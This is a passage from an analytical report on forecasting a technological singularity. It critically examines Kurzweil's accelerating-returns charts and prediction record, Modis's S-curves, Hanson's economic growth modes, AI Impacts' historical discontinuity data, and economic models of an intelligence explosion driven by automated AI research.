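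Combining the two lists removes the pattern. From the steam pump onwards, the gaps between milestones are 90, 110 and 90 years, with no acceleration. The pattern comes from plotting a list that becomes sparser with age on a log axis, and people do tend to remember more of recent history than of the distant past. The axes alone don't create it, since evenly spaced milestones would give a flat line.

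### Always near

Kelly generalised the point in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a 2006 post on his blog, The Technium. His argument starts from an ordinary exponential. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches about 1,000 after ten years. On a linear chart, its value at year five is only 3% of the chart's height, and the curve appears to shoot up near the end. If the chart is extended to twenty years, the value at year ten shrinks to 0.1% of the height, so the earlier rise looks flat and the curve appears to shoot up near year twenty instead. On a log scale the whole curve is a straight line and no year stands out.

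An exponential therefore looks steepest where the chart ends. Kelly says that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn Kurzweil's chart in 1800, he would have found the singularity happening then, and that an observer in 3006 would also find it near. He concludes that this kind of singularity is a mirage that moves with the viewer.

Kelly's argument works against exponentials but would fail against a true hyperbola, because observers in different centuries who measured its doubling times accurately would all calculate the same t\*. His essay treats the two cases together and calls some charts log-log when only one axis is logarithmic. Neither problem weakens his reply much, because Kurzweil doesn't claim that the trend is hyperbolic, and his countdown chart sets t\* to the present instead of estimating it.

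Kelly also argued that we only assume humans are intelligent enough to start a runaway. To do so, a mind must be able to build a smarter mind that can itself build a smarter one. Chimpanzees cannot do this, even though they are far more intelligent than ants.

In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) agreed that an exponential is smooth and looks the same everywhere, and that the singularity is not a discrete event. He meant "singularity" as a comparison to a black hole's event horizon, not as a reference to infinity. He called Drum's extension of the log-log line "utterly invalid" because a log axis of time before the present cannot run into the future. The chart was only meant to show that evolution had accelerated in the past. A forecaster may extend a line only when time is on a linear axis, and only after checking that the technologies behind it won't reach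 a limit.

He argued that smooth growth can still have large consequences. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 connected computers to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the internet grew from 10 million to 80 million in the same number of doublings. The curve looked identical on a log chart, but the consequences were far greater. He thought chimpanzees fell just short of the threshold because they lack what it takes to create technology, whereas humans had already begun to model parts of their own brains.

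The internet example does answer Kelly's claim that no point on an exponential matters. A particular level can matter, as when a rising river reaches the top of its banks, but the reason it matters has to come from outside the curve. Kurzweil has such a level for 2023, the capacity of a brain, and a much more arbitrary one for 2045. The countdown chart shows neither level, and Kurzweil had ruled out extending it, so it gave no support to either date.

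### A shift that nobody inside can see

Kelly did expect a great change. In the Technium essay he called it a "phase shift" to a new level of organisation, as when neurons form a mind. He wrote that, from a neuron's position, nothing happens except that more neurons slowly gather. Kelly considered language and writing singularities of a sort, but he thought the people who acquired them noticed no break. He illustrated this with a story in which one caveman announces that they are all talking and another asks what he means by talking. He expected life to feel ordinary over the next hundred years while the change took place, and people to recognise it only afterwards.

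This is a plausible account of how a large change might feel, but it can hardly support a forecast, because Kelly names no quantity approaching a threshold and gives no date. If people noticed nothing, that would fit his account, but it would also fit no change at all. His only clearly falsifiable claim is that the transition won't feel cataclysmic. A sudden disaster, or AI taking over most work within a few years, would count against it.

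A transition can also sometimes be detected from inside. In the random network described earlier, the number of links at a single node gives almost no sign of the transition, but someone inside the network who measures the largest cluster can see the threshold approaching. Kelly's neurons cannot take such measurements, but people sometimes can if they know which quantity to measure.

Kelly (2026) reconsidered in his newsletter after a reader named Michael objected that the log-scale argument proves only that no point on a curve has a special rate of growth. A phase transition does not require a change in that rate, so a smooth curve cannot rule one out. Kelly agreed, and said that he and others had confused the phase transition with an intelligence explosion, which is only one way of reaching it. He thought the two should be kept separate and that a phase transition could come "any day now",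 long before the singularity.

Michael's objection is correct, and it limits the 2006 essay to the claim that nobody can find a singularity by looking at the shape of an exponential. Kelly's "any day now" is still not a forecast, because he gives no threshold and no measure of how near it is. It also fits poorly with his earlier view that people cannot perceive such a shift until it is over. If that view is right, a shift could have begun already, and nobody could tell whether his new expectation had come true.

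### Modis and the S-curve

In *The Singularity Myth*, the physicist Theodore Modis (2006) wrote that Kurzweil's milestone data came from two of Modis's own articles, which used fourteen lists of milestones. One list consisted of Modis's own guesses, and he had added the dates to another, in both cases influenced by the other twelve. One source was a biology professor's class assignment on the internet. Only Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar" gave dates all the way from the Big Bang to the internet. Kurzweil then added the average of thirteen of the lists as a fifteenth and presented them all as independent sources. This damages his case, because agreement between independent lists was the best answer to the charge that someone had picked the milestones to fit.

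Modis also holds that nothing in nature grows exponentially for long, and that every such curve is the early part of a logistic. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) calculates that a logistic falls visibly below its matching exponential, by about 15%, once growth reaches 13% of the ceiling. He infers from examples such as American oil production that a trend already having a serious effect on society can grow further by at most a factor of about fourteen.

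That inference is weak. Modis shows that the "knee" of an exponential, the point where it seems to take off, depends on the scale of the chart, yet he uses it to locate the ceiling. His forecasts of ceilings have also been poor. He expected internet use outside America and the European Union to level off at 33% of the population within ten years, and then to rise again later as poorer countries built networks. By 2022 about two-thirds of the whole world was online. Early data contain almost no information about a logistic's ceiling, as the earlier comparison of growth curves showed.

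Kurzweil argues in his defence that new S-curves take over from old ones. In *There will be no singularity*, Modis (2011) replied that periods of slow growth separate these curves, and in 2012 he added that a larger S-curve bounds the whole series. The slow periods matter more for a forecast, because a ten-year gap between technologies could considerably delay the singularity Kurzweil predicts for 2045 without refuting his law of accelerating returns.

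Modis made a forecast that can be compared with Kurzweil's. In a twenty-year update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he writes that an exponential trend would have brought new cosmic milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none appeared. His logistic curve puts the next one around 2033, possibly a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. Someone else might count the smartphone or deep learning as a milestone, so the result depends on the same kind of personal choice that weakens the original lists.

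### Kurzweil's forecasting record

In 1999 Kurzweil published predictions for 2009 and 2019 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Early in 2010 he counted 108 for 2009 and marked 89 as entirely correct and 13 as essentially correct, meaning that they would come true within a few years. He marked three as partially correct, two as about ten years early and one as wrong. John Rennie reported these figures in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010) and disputed several of Kurzweil's assessments. For instance, Kurzweil marked his prediction that three-dimensional chips would be common as correct, although such chips were still a niche product.

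In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) split the same material into 172 predictions and asked volunteers to grade them from true to false. A second group graded them separately and more harshly. In a 2020 repeat, 34 assessors graded 105 predictions for 2019, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* summarised the grades.

| Who scored | Predictions | True or nearly true | False or nearly false |
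|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 108 for 2009 | 94% | 3% |
| Armstrong's nine assessors | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Second volunteer group | 172 for 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 assessors in 2020 | 105 for 2019 | 24% | 67% |

Luu graded a different collection, Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions, and found 7% of them accurate. An admirer had cited the same list to support a claim of 86% accuracy. Some of the disagreement comes from how people split up and interpret the predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's assessors marked the first half false and the second true, so Kurzweil scored one out of two even though the idea failed.

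Armstrong still called him an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment, because the claims were often specific and guessing would have done much worse than 30%. That judgment seems fair for the 2009 predictions. The assessors graded 52% of the predictions for 2019 as plainly false, and they were unanimous on only five, all of which they graded false. Several of the failed predictions involved virtual reality so convincing that people couldn't tell whether a visitor was physically present.

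Luu blames many of the errors on Kurzweil habitually rounding up data. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year, and that within ten years the gain would exceed a year per year. Luu puts the actual gain at about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and finds that the trend was roughly linear or slowing. Kurzweil had no well-measured exponential to extend, but assumed one because his law covers all technology.

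Some readers suspect that Kurzweil's predictions will come true, but later than he expects. If everything takes twice as long as he expected in 1999, human-level AI will arrive in 2059 instead of 2029. Doubling the time is probably too crude a correction for AI, since one reader of Armstrong's assessment noted that most of the errors were about hardware and biology. The software predictions did better, and several, including speech recognition and everyday machine translation, came true only shortly before 2020.

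## What past breaks in growth and technology suggest

Kurzweil took his milestones from lists compiled by judgment. The economist Robin Hanson and the research group AI Impacts instead looked for breaks in measured series. Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) divided two million years of world output into a few periods of steady growth and projected when a faster one might begin. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) collected sudden jumps in the history of technology to help judge how likely such a jump is in AI.

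### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson took most of his data from the economic historian Brad De Long, who had estimated world output back to one million BC. Until recently most people lived near subsistence, so De Long could estimate early output from population. For the oldest dates Hanson substituted newer estimates of about 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million in 750,000 BC. His growth rate for the foraging period therefore depends on very few numbers. Growing from 10,000 people to the 4 million alive when farming began takes 8.6 doublings, or one every 230,000 years.

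He first fitted a sum of exponentials. Each exponential is a growth mode with its own constant doubling time. A fast mode starts out too small to notice, grows inside the old economy and eventually overtakes it. The sum needed four modes to fit well, and one of them, which doubled every 58 years and led from 1730 to 1903, had no obvious meaning. It seemed to be there only because the industrial revolution was more gradual than a plain sum allows. Hanson preferred a formula that joins an old mode x to a new mode y with adjustable abruptness:

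output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

With a equal to 1 this is the plain sum. A larger a makes the switch sharper, and an a near zero makes it very gradual. The best fit was 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for industry. Hanson's explanation is that farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, whereas industry and farming helped each other. His revision of May 2000 has these values:

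| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Speed-up over the mode before | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – | about 16, in brain size |
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 150 times | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 250 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 145 times | over 9.2 by 2000 |

The 6.3-year doubling time for industry is shorter than the actual one, which Hanson put at about 15 years, because his formula had the economy still partway through a long transition, with growth continuing to speed up. He repeated this in his 2004 essay *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*.

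Hanson's formula had an average error of 1.7%, against 10% for the best hyperbola, which went to infinity in 2004. But his formula ought to fit better, because it has eight adjustable parameters and a hyperbola has only two or three. In a comment on Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, David Roodman complained that hardly anyone in this literature, Hanson included, had dealt systematically with how to measure quality of fit.

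### How fast and how soon

Hanson assumed that the next mode would outpace industry by about as much as earlier modes had outpaced their predecessors. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years (about 2,300 days) by 145, 150 and 250 gives 16, 15 and 9 days, or 2.3, 2.1 and 1.3 weeks in Hanson's figures. He called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

The precision of Hanson's forecast comes from his choice of formula. A plain sum of four exponentials fits almost as well as the formula he preferred, with an average error of 1.8%, and its speed-ups range from about 4 to 270 times. Dividing a 15-year doubling time by those factors gives a next doubling time of anywhere from three weeks to four years. Hanson also fitted both formulas to data that stopped in 1900 and projected the twentieth century. World output actually grew 37-fold. The plain sum gave 35-fold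 growth and his preferred formula gave only 22-fold, mostly because it put the industrial transition forty years too late.

To estimate when the next growth mode would begin, he counted how many times output had doubled in each earlier mode. By 2000 output had already doubled more times under industry than under foraging or farming, so by this count the next mode should have begun in 1976 or 1996. He got a later date, 2072, by using the 16 doublings of animal brain size, although he conceded that brain size isn't obviously comparable with output. Another way of counting gave 2067, 2075 and 2120.

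The 2072 date also assumes that growth keeps speeding up. Going from 9.2 doublings in 2000 to 16 in 2072 requires another 6.8, at an average of less than 11 years each. According to Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), world output took 19 years to double after 2000. At that pace, the sixteenth doubling would end around 2129.

Hanson's formula, run forward from 2000, gives a world economy 2.7 times larger by 2019, but the economy had only doubled by then. De Long's series includes some growth from new kinds of goods that ordinary statistics miss, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, growth in those two decades showed no sign of approaching a six-year doubling time, which is the starting point for the forecasts of a doubling time of one or two weeks.

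Hanson changed his forecast several times. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a mailing-list message of June 1998, he expected a faster growth mode within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. In May 2000 he found it "hard to escape the conclusion" that a dramatic change would probably come within a century. In the abstract of his final version, that December, he used the weaker phrase "weakly suggests".

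His 2008 article for IEEE Spectrum, *Economics Of The Singularity*, made the bolder forecast that growth would speed up by 60 to 250 times, so that an economy doubling every 15 years would soon double in a week to a month. The arithmetic is wrong, because dividing 15 years by 60 to 250 gives three weeks to three months. A week to a month follows only if the economy is already doubling every six years.

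According to the article, if the transition were as gradual as the industrial revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable change, and it might grow a million-fold in the two years after that. Hanson argued that only an innovation affecting nearly everything could cause such growth. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so he looked to machines that could replace human labour. In 2008 he thought the best route to them was copying human brains into software. In a later passage quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he names AI in general as the most likely cause and expects the transition to take roughly a decade.

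### A pattern drawn from two or three cases

Holtz, in *All of Brian Holtz's Comments + Replies*, objected that there are "just two particular transitions in all of human history", and that calling them phase shifts makes them sound like instances of a law. Hanson answered in IEEE Spectrum that it would be foolish either to expect every pattern to continue or to ignore the ones we have. He had also written in 2000 that forecasts of farming or industry would have seemed just as fantastic beforehand.

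That is a reasonable defence of looking at the pattern, but a rough calculation shows how uncertain a forecast based on it would be. There have been about 27 doublings of output and two new modes since foraging began, so if every doubling carries the same chance of starting a new mode, that chance is about 7%. At 19 years per doubling, the chance of a new mode within the next century is about one in three. Because this estimate rests on only two events, the usual 90% range for the chance within a century runs from about 7% to 70%. Hanson's claim that a transition is overdue also assumes that all modes last for a similar number of doublings, and only two modes have finished.

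In his blog post *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, he extends the series back to genomes, which he thinks doubled about every half billion years before animal brains began doubling every thirty million. That is a speed-up of only 17 times. If an economy doubling every 15 years sped up by the same factor, it would then double in almost a year, so including this older case makes the forecast much vaguer.

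The estimates for past growth modes are also uncertain. A mailing-list reply from March 2000, *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, quotes an earlier table of Hanson's in which foragers doubled every 130,000 years, only about ten times faster than the mode before them. If the next speed-up were also tenfold, the new doubling time would be seven months. By May, Hanson had new figures for deep prehistory and was using brains as the earlier mode, and the three speed-ups were similar. That agreement is sensitive to the choice of data and earlier mode, though nothing suggests that he chose the data to produce it.

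Roodman points out an odd implication of the model. If the modes are exponentials that simply add up, all of them were already present among our ape-like ancestors. Yet if the industrial economy had always doubled every 15 years, it would have been too small to support one person before the early fifteenth century. Hanson suggests that a new mode might instead become possible only once the economy reaches a certain size. This is more believable and closer to a phase transition with output as the control parameter, but it makes the date of a new mode depend on an unknown threshold.

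In *Testing My Growth Model*, another blog post, Hanson proposes a historical test. He predicts that growth sped up smoothly from about 100,000 to 5,000 years ago, without the burst of creativity that many archaeologists had placed around 50,000 years ago. He cites stone-tipped spears far older than expected and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan that resembles much later ones. These finds count against a sudden creative revolution, but they don't favour his growth modes over a single hyperbola, which also implies gradual acceleration. He also predicts a change, within a century or so, to an economy that doubles every month or faster. One reader replied that most people who had heard this prediction would be dead if growth took off in 2130.

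More recent work suggests that growth within a mode may not be exponential. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) study total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain. Across countries and periods, they find that it rises by amounts that don't depend on its current level, as in the growth law with p equal to 0. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, found that these increases became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930, with percentage growth in productivity slowing after each break. These findings don't refute Hanson's modes, because output also depends on how fast labour and capital grow, and they provide little evidence about foragers. But they give forecasters a second description of the industrial era, with three modest breaks instead of Hanson's one huge break.

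### How AI Impacts measured jumps

AI Impacts studied individual technologies, where there are far more cases. Its researchers started with inventions that seemed likely to have caused a jump. They found these through their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from others. Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* reports that they offered bounties of $50 to $500 for strong examples. For each invention, they looked for measures with historical data, such as the pounds of cotton one person could gin in a day.

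They then compared each new data point with the earlier trend. In 1986, the highest temperature at which any known material could superconduct (carry current without resistance) was about 35 kelvin. In 1987, a new compound of yttrium, barium, copper and oxygen raised the record to about 93 kelvin. The record had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, so the extra 58 kelvin equaled 141 years of progress at the earlier rate. Only one year had passed, so the discontinuity was 140 years. For exponential trends, the calculation uses percentage growth instead.

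AI Impacts counted anything above ten years as substantial and anything above a hundred as large. It called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to stand well outside it, which was a matter of judgment. Some results:

| Event | Measure | Jump, in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Message speed across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
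| Eiffel Tower, 1889 | Tallest structure ever built | about 10,000 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| R-7 missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | about 500 |
| Penicillin, 1940s | US deaths from syphilis | under 10 |
| Chess programs, 1984–2018 | Elo rating | none above 10 |
| AlexNet, 2012 | Errors in labelling images | under 10 |

The neural network AlexNet persuaded many researchers to take up deep learning, so a breakthrough can be important without showing up as a jump. But the comparison was weak because the trend was based on only two earlier years of competition results.

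The researchers examined 38 trends in about 21 areas and found 88 substantial discontinuities in 20 of them. Of these discontinuities, 39 were large, but only 14 were both large and robust, and those 14 came from ten events. Grace (2020) counts 37 trends in *Discontinuous progress in history* but reports the same ten events. AI Impacts kept the same main figures when it updated its pages in March 2021, so the study doesn't cover later large language models.

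### Whether this gives a base rate for AI

About a third of the trends contained a large, robust jump. The researchers call this a loose upper bound on the rate for technology in general, because they looked for trends that had jumped. They may also have missed some jumps, because they followed some trends for only a short time. Poor early data can also make a trend appear to jump when it didn't. Two cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, each look like an advance of over a thousand years, but this may only be because so little is known about earlier gins.

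Whether a technology appears to break from its past trend depends heavily on the measure. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the trend in destruction per pound. The evidence on cost is weak, but it gives no clear sign that they were ahead in destruction per dollar. AI Impacts sorted its measures by how closely they matched what people wanted from the technology. Sixteen trends for a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size, accounted for 73 of the 88 discontinuities. Six trends that came closer to a product's purpose had only two, neither large. Six trends are too few to be conclusive, but the difference is what one would expect if engineers can push one feature very far by neglecting the others. A sudden leap in the size of an AI model would therefore be limited evidence of a leap in its usefulness.

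The size and number of discontinuities also depend on the curve fitted to the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships had eleven discontinuities against the usual linear or exponential trends and none against a hyperbola. So a forecaster who already believes that growth is hyperbolic will find fewer discontinuities in the same history.

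The probability these counts imply depends on how one calculates the rate. The average trend had 0.001 large, robust jumps a year, or about a 1% chance in a decade. Pooling all the years of all the trends gives 0.02% a year, but AI Impacts warns that this figure depends heavily on how many thousands of poorly recorded years one includes. Of the new data points, 1.4% were large, robust jumps. On an AI benchmark with a new record every month, that rate would mean one such jump about every six years, whereas the yearly average would mean one every thousand years.

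Measuring jumps in years also suits AI badly because AI improves so quickly. If a capability doubles every year, a ten-year discontinuity is a thousand-fold improvement, and a hundred-year one is a factor of about 10³⁰. A model 30 times better than the one released the day before would be astonishing, but it would be only five years ahead of the trend, so AI Impacts wouldn't count it as a discontinuity. The low rate of hundred-year jumps in slow technologies is therefore weak evidence that AI won't make jumps large enough to matter.

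AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* applies the historical record to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. Written while the investigation was still incomplete, it puts the chance of a large jump quite low before considering anything special about AGI. It finds the arguments that AGI is different "uncompelling, but not decisively so". The low starting point seems right for a given measure in a given decade, but putting a precise percentage on it would be a mistake, for the reasons above.

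### A faster economy and a jump in one measure

Hanson counted new growth modes, which are lasting changes in the growth rate of the whole economy, whereas AI Impacts counted discontinuities in individual measures, which can leave a measure's growth rate unchanged. In 1957 the R-7 missile put the speed of delivering a weapon 500 years ahead of its trend, but Hanson notes that no particular technology had much visible effect on world output between 1950 and 2003.

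A growth rate can also change without a jump. The first jet-propelled car was not itself a discontinuity in land speed records, but just after it the record went from rising by 1.8 miles per hour a year to rising by 164, about ninety times as fast. That increase is within the range of Hanson's speed-ups, but it affected only a few racing cars.

Whether a change counts as a jump can depend on how often someone measures it. In Hanson's scenario the economy grows a million-fold in two years, which is 20 doublings, or 300 years of growth at the old rate. Growth would be smooth throughout, so daily measurements of output would show no step worth even ten years, but measurements taken two years apart would show a discontinuity of almost three centuries.

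A forecast of abrupt change in AI therefore has to specify a measure and whether its level or its growth rate will change. AI Impacts' cases are evidence about whether a single AI system will suddenly outclass the one before it, but they provide almost no evidence about whether AI could make the world economy grow ten times faster. The historical evidence on that question comes from two completed transitions.

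## The equations of an intelligence explosion

Hanson and AI Impacts looked for breaks in past records. But AI systems that do AI research would be a new cause of growth, which some forecasters model directly. They start from I. J. Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and "the intelligence of man would be left far behind".

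Good's argument gives a reason to expect each machine to improve on the last, but an explosion also requires progress to speed up, which means the improvements have to get larger or come sooner. If every improvement has the same size and takes the same time, progress is steady. If the successive improvements are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, they never add up to more than 2.

In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, worked through a case in which AI systems take over the research that keeps computer speeds doubling (retold by Ord in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*). Their first doubling takes two years and leaves them running twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, so in this model computing speed becomes infinite at the end of year 4.

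In this example, further doublings never get harder. In reality, chip research has needed more and more people and money, and a new generation of chips takes time to manufacture. Current models keep Solomonoff's loop but allow for diminishing returns.

### Returns to research effort

The equation behind most of these models comes from the economist Charles Jones, who proposed it in 1995 to describe technology in general:

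dA/dt = δE^λ A^(1 − β)

For AI, A is the quality of the software, E is the amount of research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ describes the gain from adding researchers. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Economists usually expect λ to be below 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed research staff, each doubling of A divides its percentage growth rate by 2^β.

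Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so E = kA for some constant k. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = cA^(1 + λ − β)

where c = δk^λ. This is the growth law from the start of the report, with the growth exponent p equal to 1 + λ − β, so the model blows up whenever λ is larger than β.

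Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, express the same condition through the returns to research effort, r = λ/β. When A doubles, the extra researchers multiply the pace of progress by 2^λ and the harder ideas divide it by 2^β. With λ = 1.4 and β = 1, the pace is multiplied by 2.6 and divided by 2, so progress becomes 1.3 times as fast and the next doubling speeds it up again. With λ = 0.7 and the same β, the pace is multiplied by only 1.6 before being halved, so progress slows to 0.8 of its earlier pace. At r = 1 the two effects cancel and growth stays exponential. Both r and p equal 1 at this threshold, but they are different quantities. For example, λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5 give r = 1.4 and p = 1.2.

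Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that diminishing returns make an intelligence explosion unlikely. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. His example closest to AI is hardware. Between 1971 and 2014, hardware capacity doubled about every two years, in line with Moore's law, but the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold, so companies needed more labour and capital to sustain that pace.

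That example implies an r of about 5, far above the threshold. In Jones's equation, the growth rate stays constant if E^λ rises in step with A^β, and r is then the number of doublings of A per doubling of effort. Forty-three years at one doubling every two years makes 21.5 doublings of A, while an eighteen-fold increase in effort is 4.2 doublings. This estimate overstates the case for a loop driven by researchers alone, because the spending also paid for equipment. Still, Thorstad's evidence shows that β is above zero, which no current modeller denies, but not that r is below 1.

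Thorstad also argues that an explosion requires fast growth to last while intelligence rises by several orders of magnitude, and that nobody can establish this by extrapolating a current growth rate. One of his examples is hyperbolic population growth, which ended. This objection is harder to answer because any estimate of r relies on past data.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published estimates of r for AI software in 2025. They used historical data from three subfields of AI research and measured research effort by the number of people publishing papers in each. Chan and colleagues report that the central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% credible intervals run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21. If the statistical model is right, each interval has a 90% probability of containing the true value. Two of the intervals extend below 1, so the results for those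 subfields are compatible with progress that fades after full automation.

The estimates of r may also be biased. Companies were using more and more computing power during the same years, so some gains attributed to researchers may have come from compute, which would make r too high. For example, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, gives large gains in big training runs but fairly small gains in small ones, so its value depended on growing compute. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, which could make r too low. Counting authors could bias r in either direction, depending on where one draws the boundary of a field.

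The average value of λ across the three subfields is oddly high, at 1.40. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times faster, although the usual theory is that they should get in each other's way. Unmeasured growth in compute could produce a value this high.

### Tenfold faster in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues use these averages, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, to estimate how fast progress would accelerate after full automation. Because λ exceeds β by 0.39, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.39, or 1.31, and each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double training efficiency. Progress would become ten times faster after about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine, and nine doublings would take 17 months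 in total. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

The result depends heavily on r. The table shows the result for other values of r, keeping β at 1.01 and the first doubling at 4.5 months.

| r | Each doubling's length, relative to the last | Ten times today's pace after | Blow-up after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 97% | 10 years | 11 years |
| 1.2 | 87% | 31 months | 34 months |
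| 1.39 | 76% | 17 months | 19 months |
| 1.9 | 53% | 9 months | 10 months |

Even the ratio r doesn't determine the timetable, because the speed of acceleration depends on λ − β. If both exponents were half as large, r would still be 1.39, but progress would take 32 months to become ten times faster. Historical trends give a better estimate of the ratio than of either exponent, so the figure of a year and a half is less certain than the claim that r is above 1.

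Reaching the tenfold pace also requires software about 370 times better than at the start, on the same computers. Chan and colleagues accept that computational and physical limits must eventually bring r below 1, and that nobody knows how much software can improve before then. Their figure of 17 months is conditional on r staying at these levels and no other bottleneck appearing.

Their 17-month calculation is cautious in one respect, because it starts from today's pace, as if adding millions of AI researchers made no immediate difference. They estimate that OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that a language model produces) each day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens while doing what would take a person up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a range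 from 2 million to 200 million, if expert-level AI needs no more compute to run than today's systems. Frontier companies now employ thousands. With λ at 1.4, a workforce a thousand times larger would speed up progress about 16,000-fold overnight. Such a jump seems less likely than a steep fall in λ as the workforce grew. Chan and colleagues warn that economists have tested these equations only against growth of a few percent a year.

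### Compute for experiments, and tasks that AI cannot do

Automated AI researchers would need computers to run experiments as well as to think. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on whether this need would stop an explosion as mixed. According to a 2025 analysis by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, a software-driven explosion isn't possible if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient training doesn't solve this problem, because it reduces the compute each experiment needs but also increases the scale of the frontier systems the experiments have to inform. The dispute therefore depends on whether small experiments can predict what works at large scale. Researchers already extrapolate successfully from very small models in some cases, and automated researchers could look for better methods of extrapolation. But some ideas help only in large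 models, as the transformer example shows.

A shortage of data could also hold back progress. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the present pace beyond 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers get around this by having models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that a computer can verify. Much of AI research allows quick tests of this kind, whereas biology often needs slow and expensive experiments. An explosion in AI research could therefore improve AI much less in other fields.

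Another objection is that A measures the wrong thing. In the derivation above, better software lets the same computers run more copies of an equally capable researcher. Ord points out that this describes an efficiency explosion, not a real intelligence explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. Treating it as a lower bound is reasonable once AI can do all the research, but until then extra copies may be of little use.

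Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, makes this the centre of his model. He observes that in Jones's equation, enough first-year computer science students could do better research than a leading scientist. He instead divides research into many tasks that depend on one another. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, α, and efficiency is the amount of research that each unit of compute produces on those tasks. Humans do the rest, so even an unlimited supply of AI labour can raise total research output only to

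(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

times what the humans could produce alone. Here σ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. At the value Tadepalli uses, 0.61, automating half the tasks allows at most a six-fold increase, while automating 90% allows one of about 370-fold. Capability without efficiency fails for a different reason: the fixed stock of computers has to spread over more tasks, and each one gets less.

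An explosion in this model requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough. Each has its own r, the number of times it doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, and the outcome depends on the smaller of the two. From recent data, Tadepalli estimates that r is 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). When he draws all the inputs at random from their ranges, an explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations.

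The 49% is useful mainly for showing how undecided the question is. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for more of the uncertainty than all the other inputs together, and published estimates of it differ by a factor of ten. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. The model also leaves out the compute that companies need for training and experiments, and a shortage of compute for either could prevent explosions that Tadepalli counts.

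AI never automates every task in his model, yet an explosion can still happen if the share left to humans shrinks quickly enough. Forecasters should therefore watch how fast that share shrinks, and not assume, as most of this literature does, that full automation must come first.

### Generation times

If r is above 1 and none of these obstacles matters, the equation gives a date for the blow-up. But Ord shows that this result depends on treating improvement as continuous.

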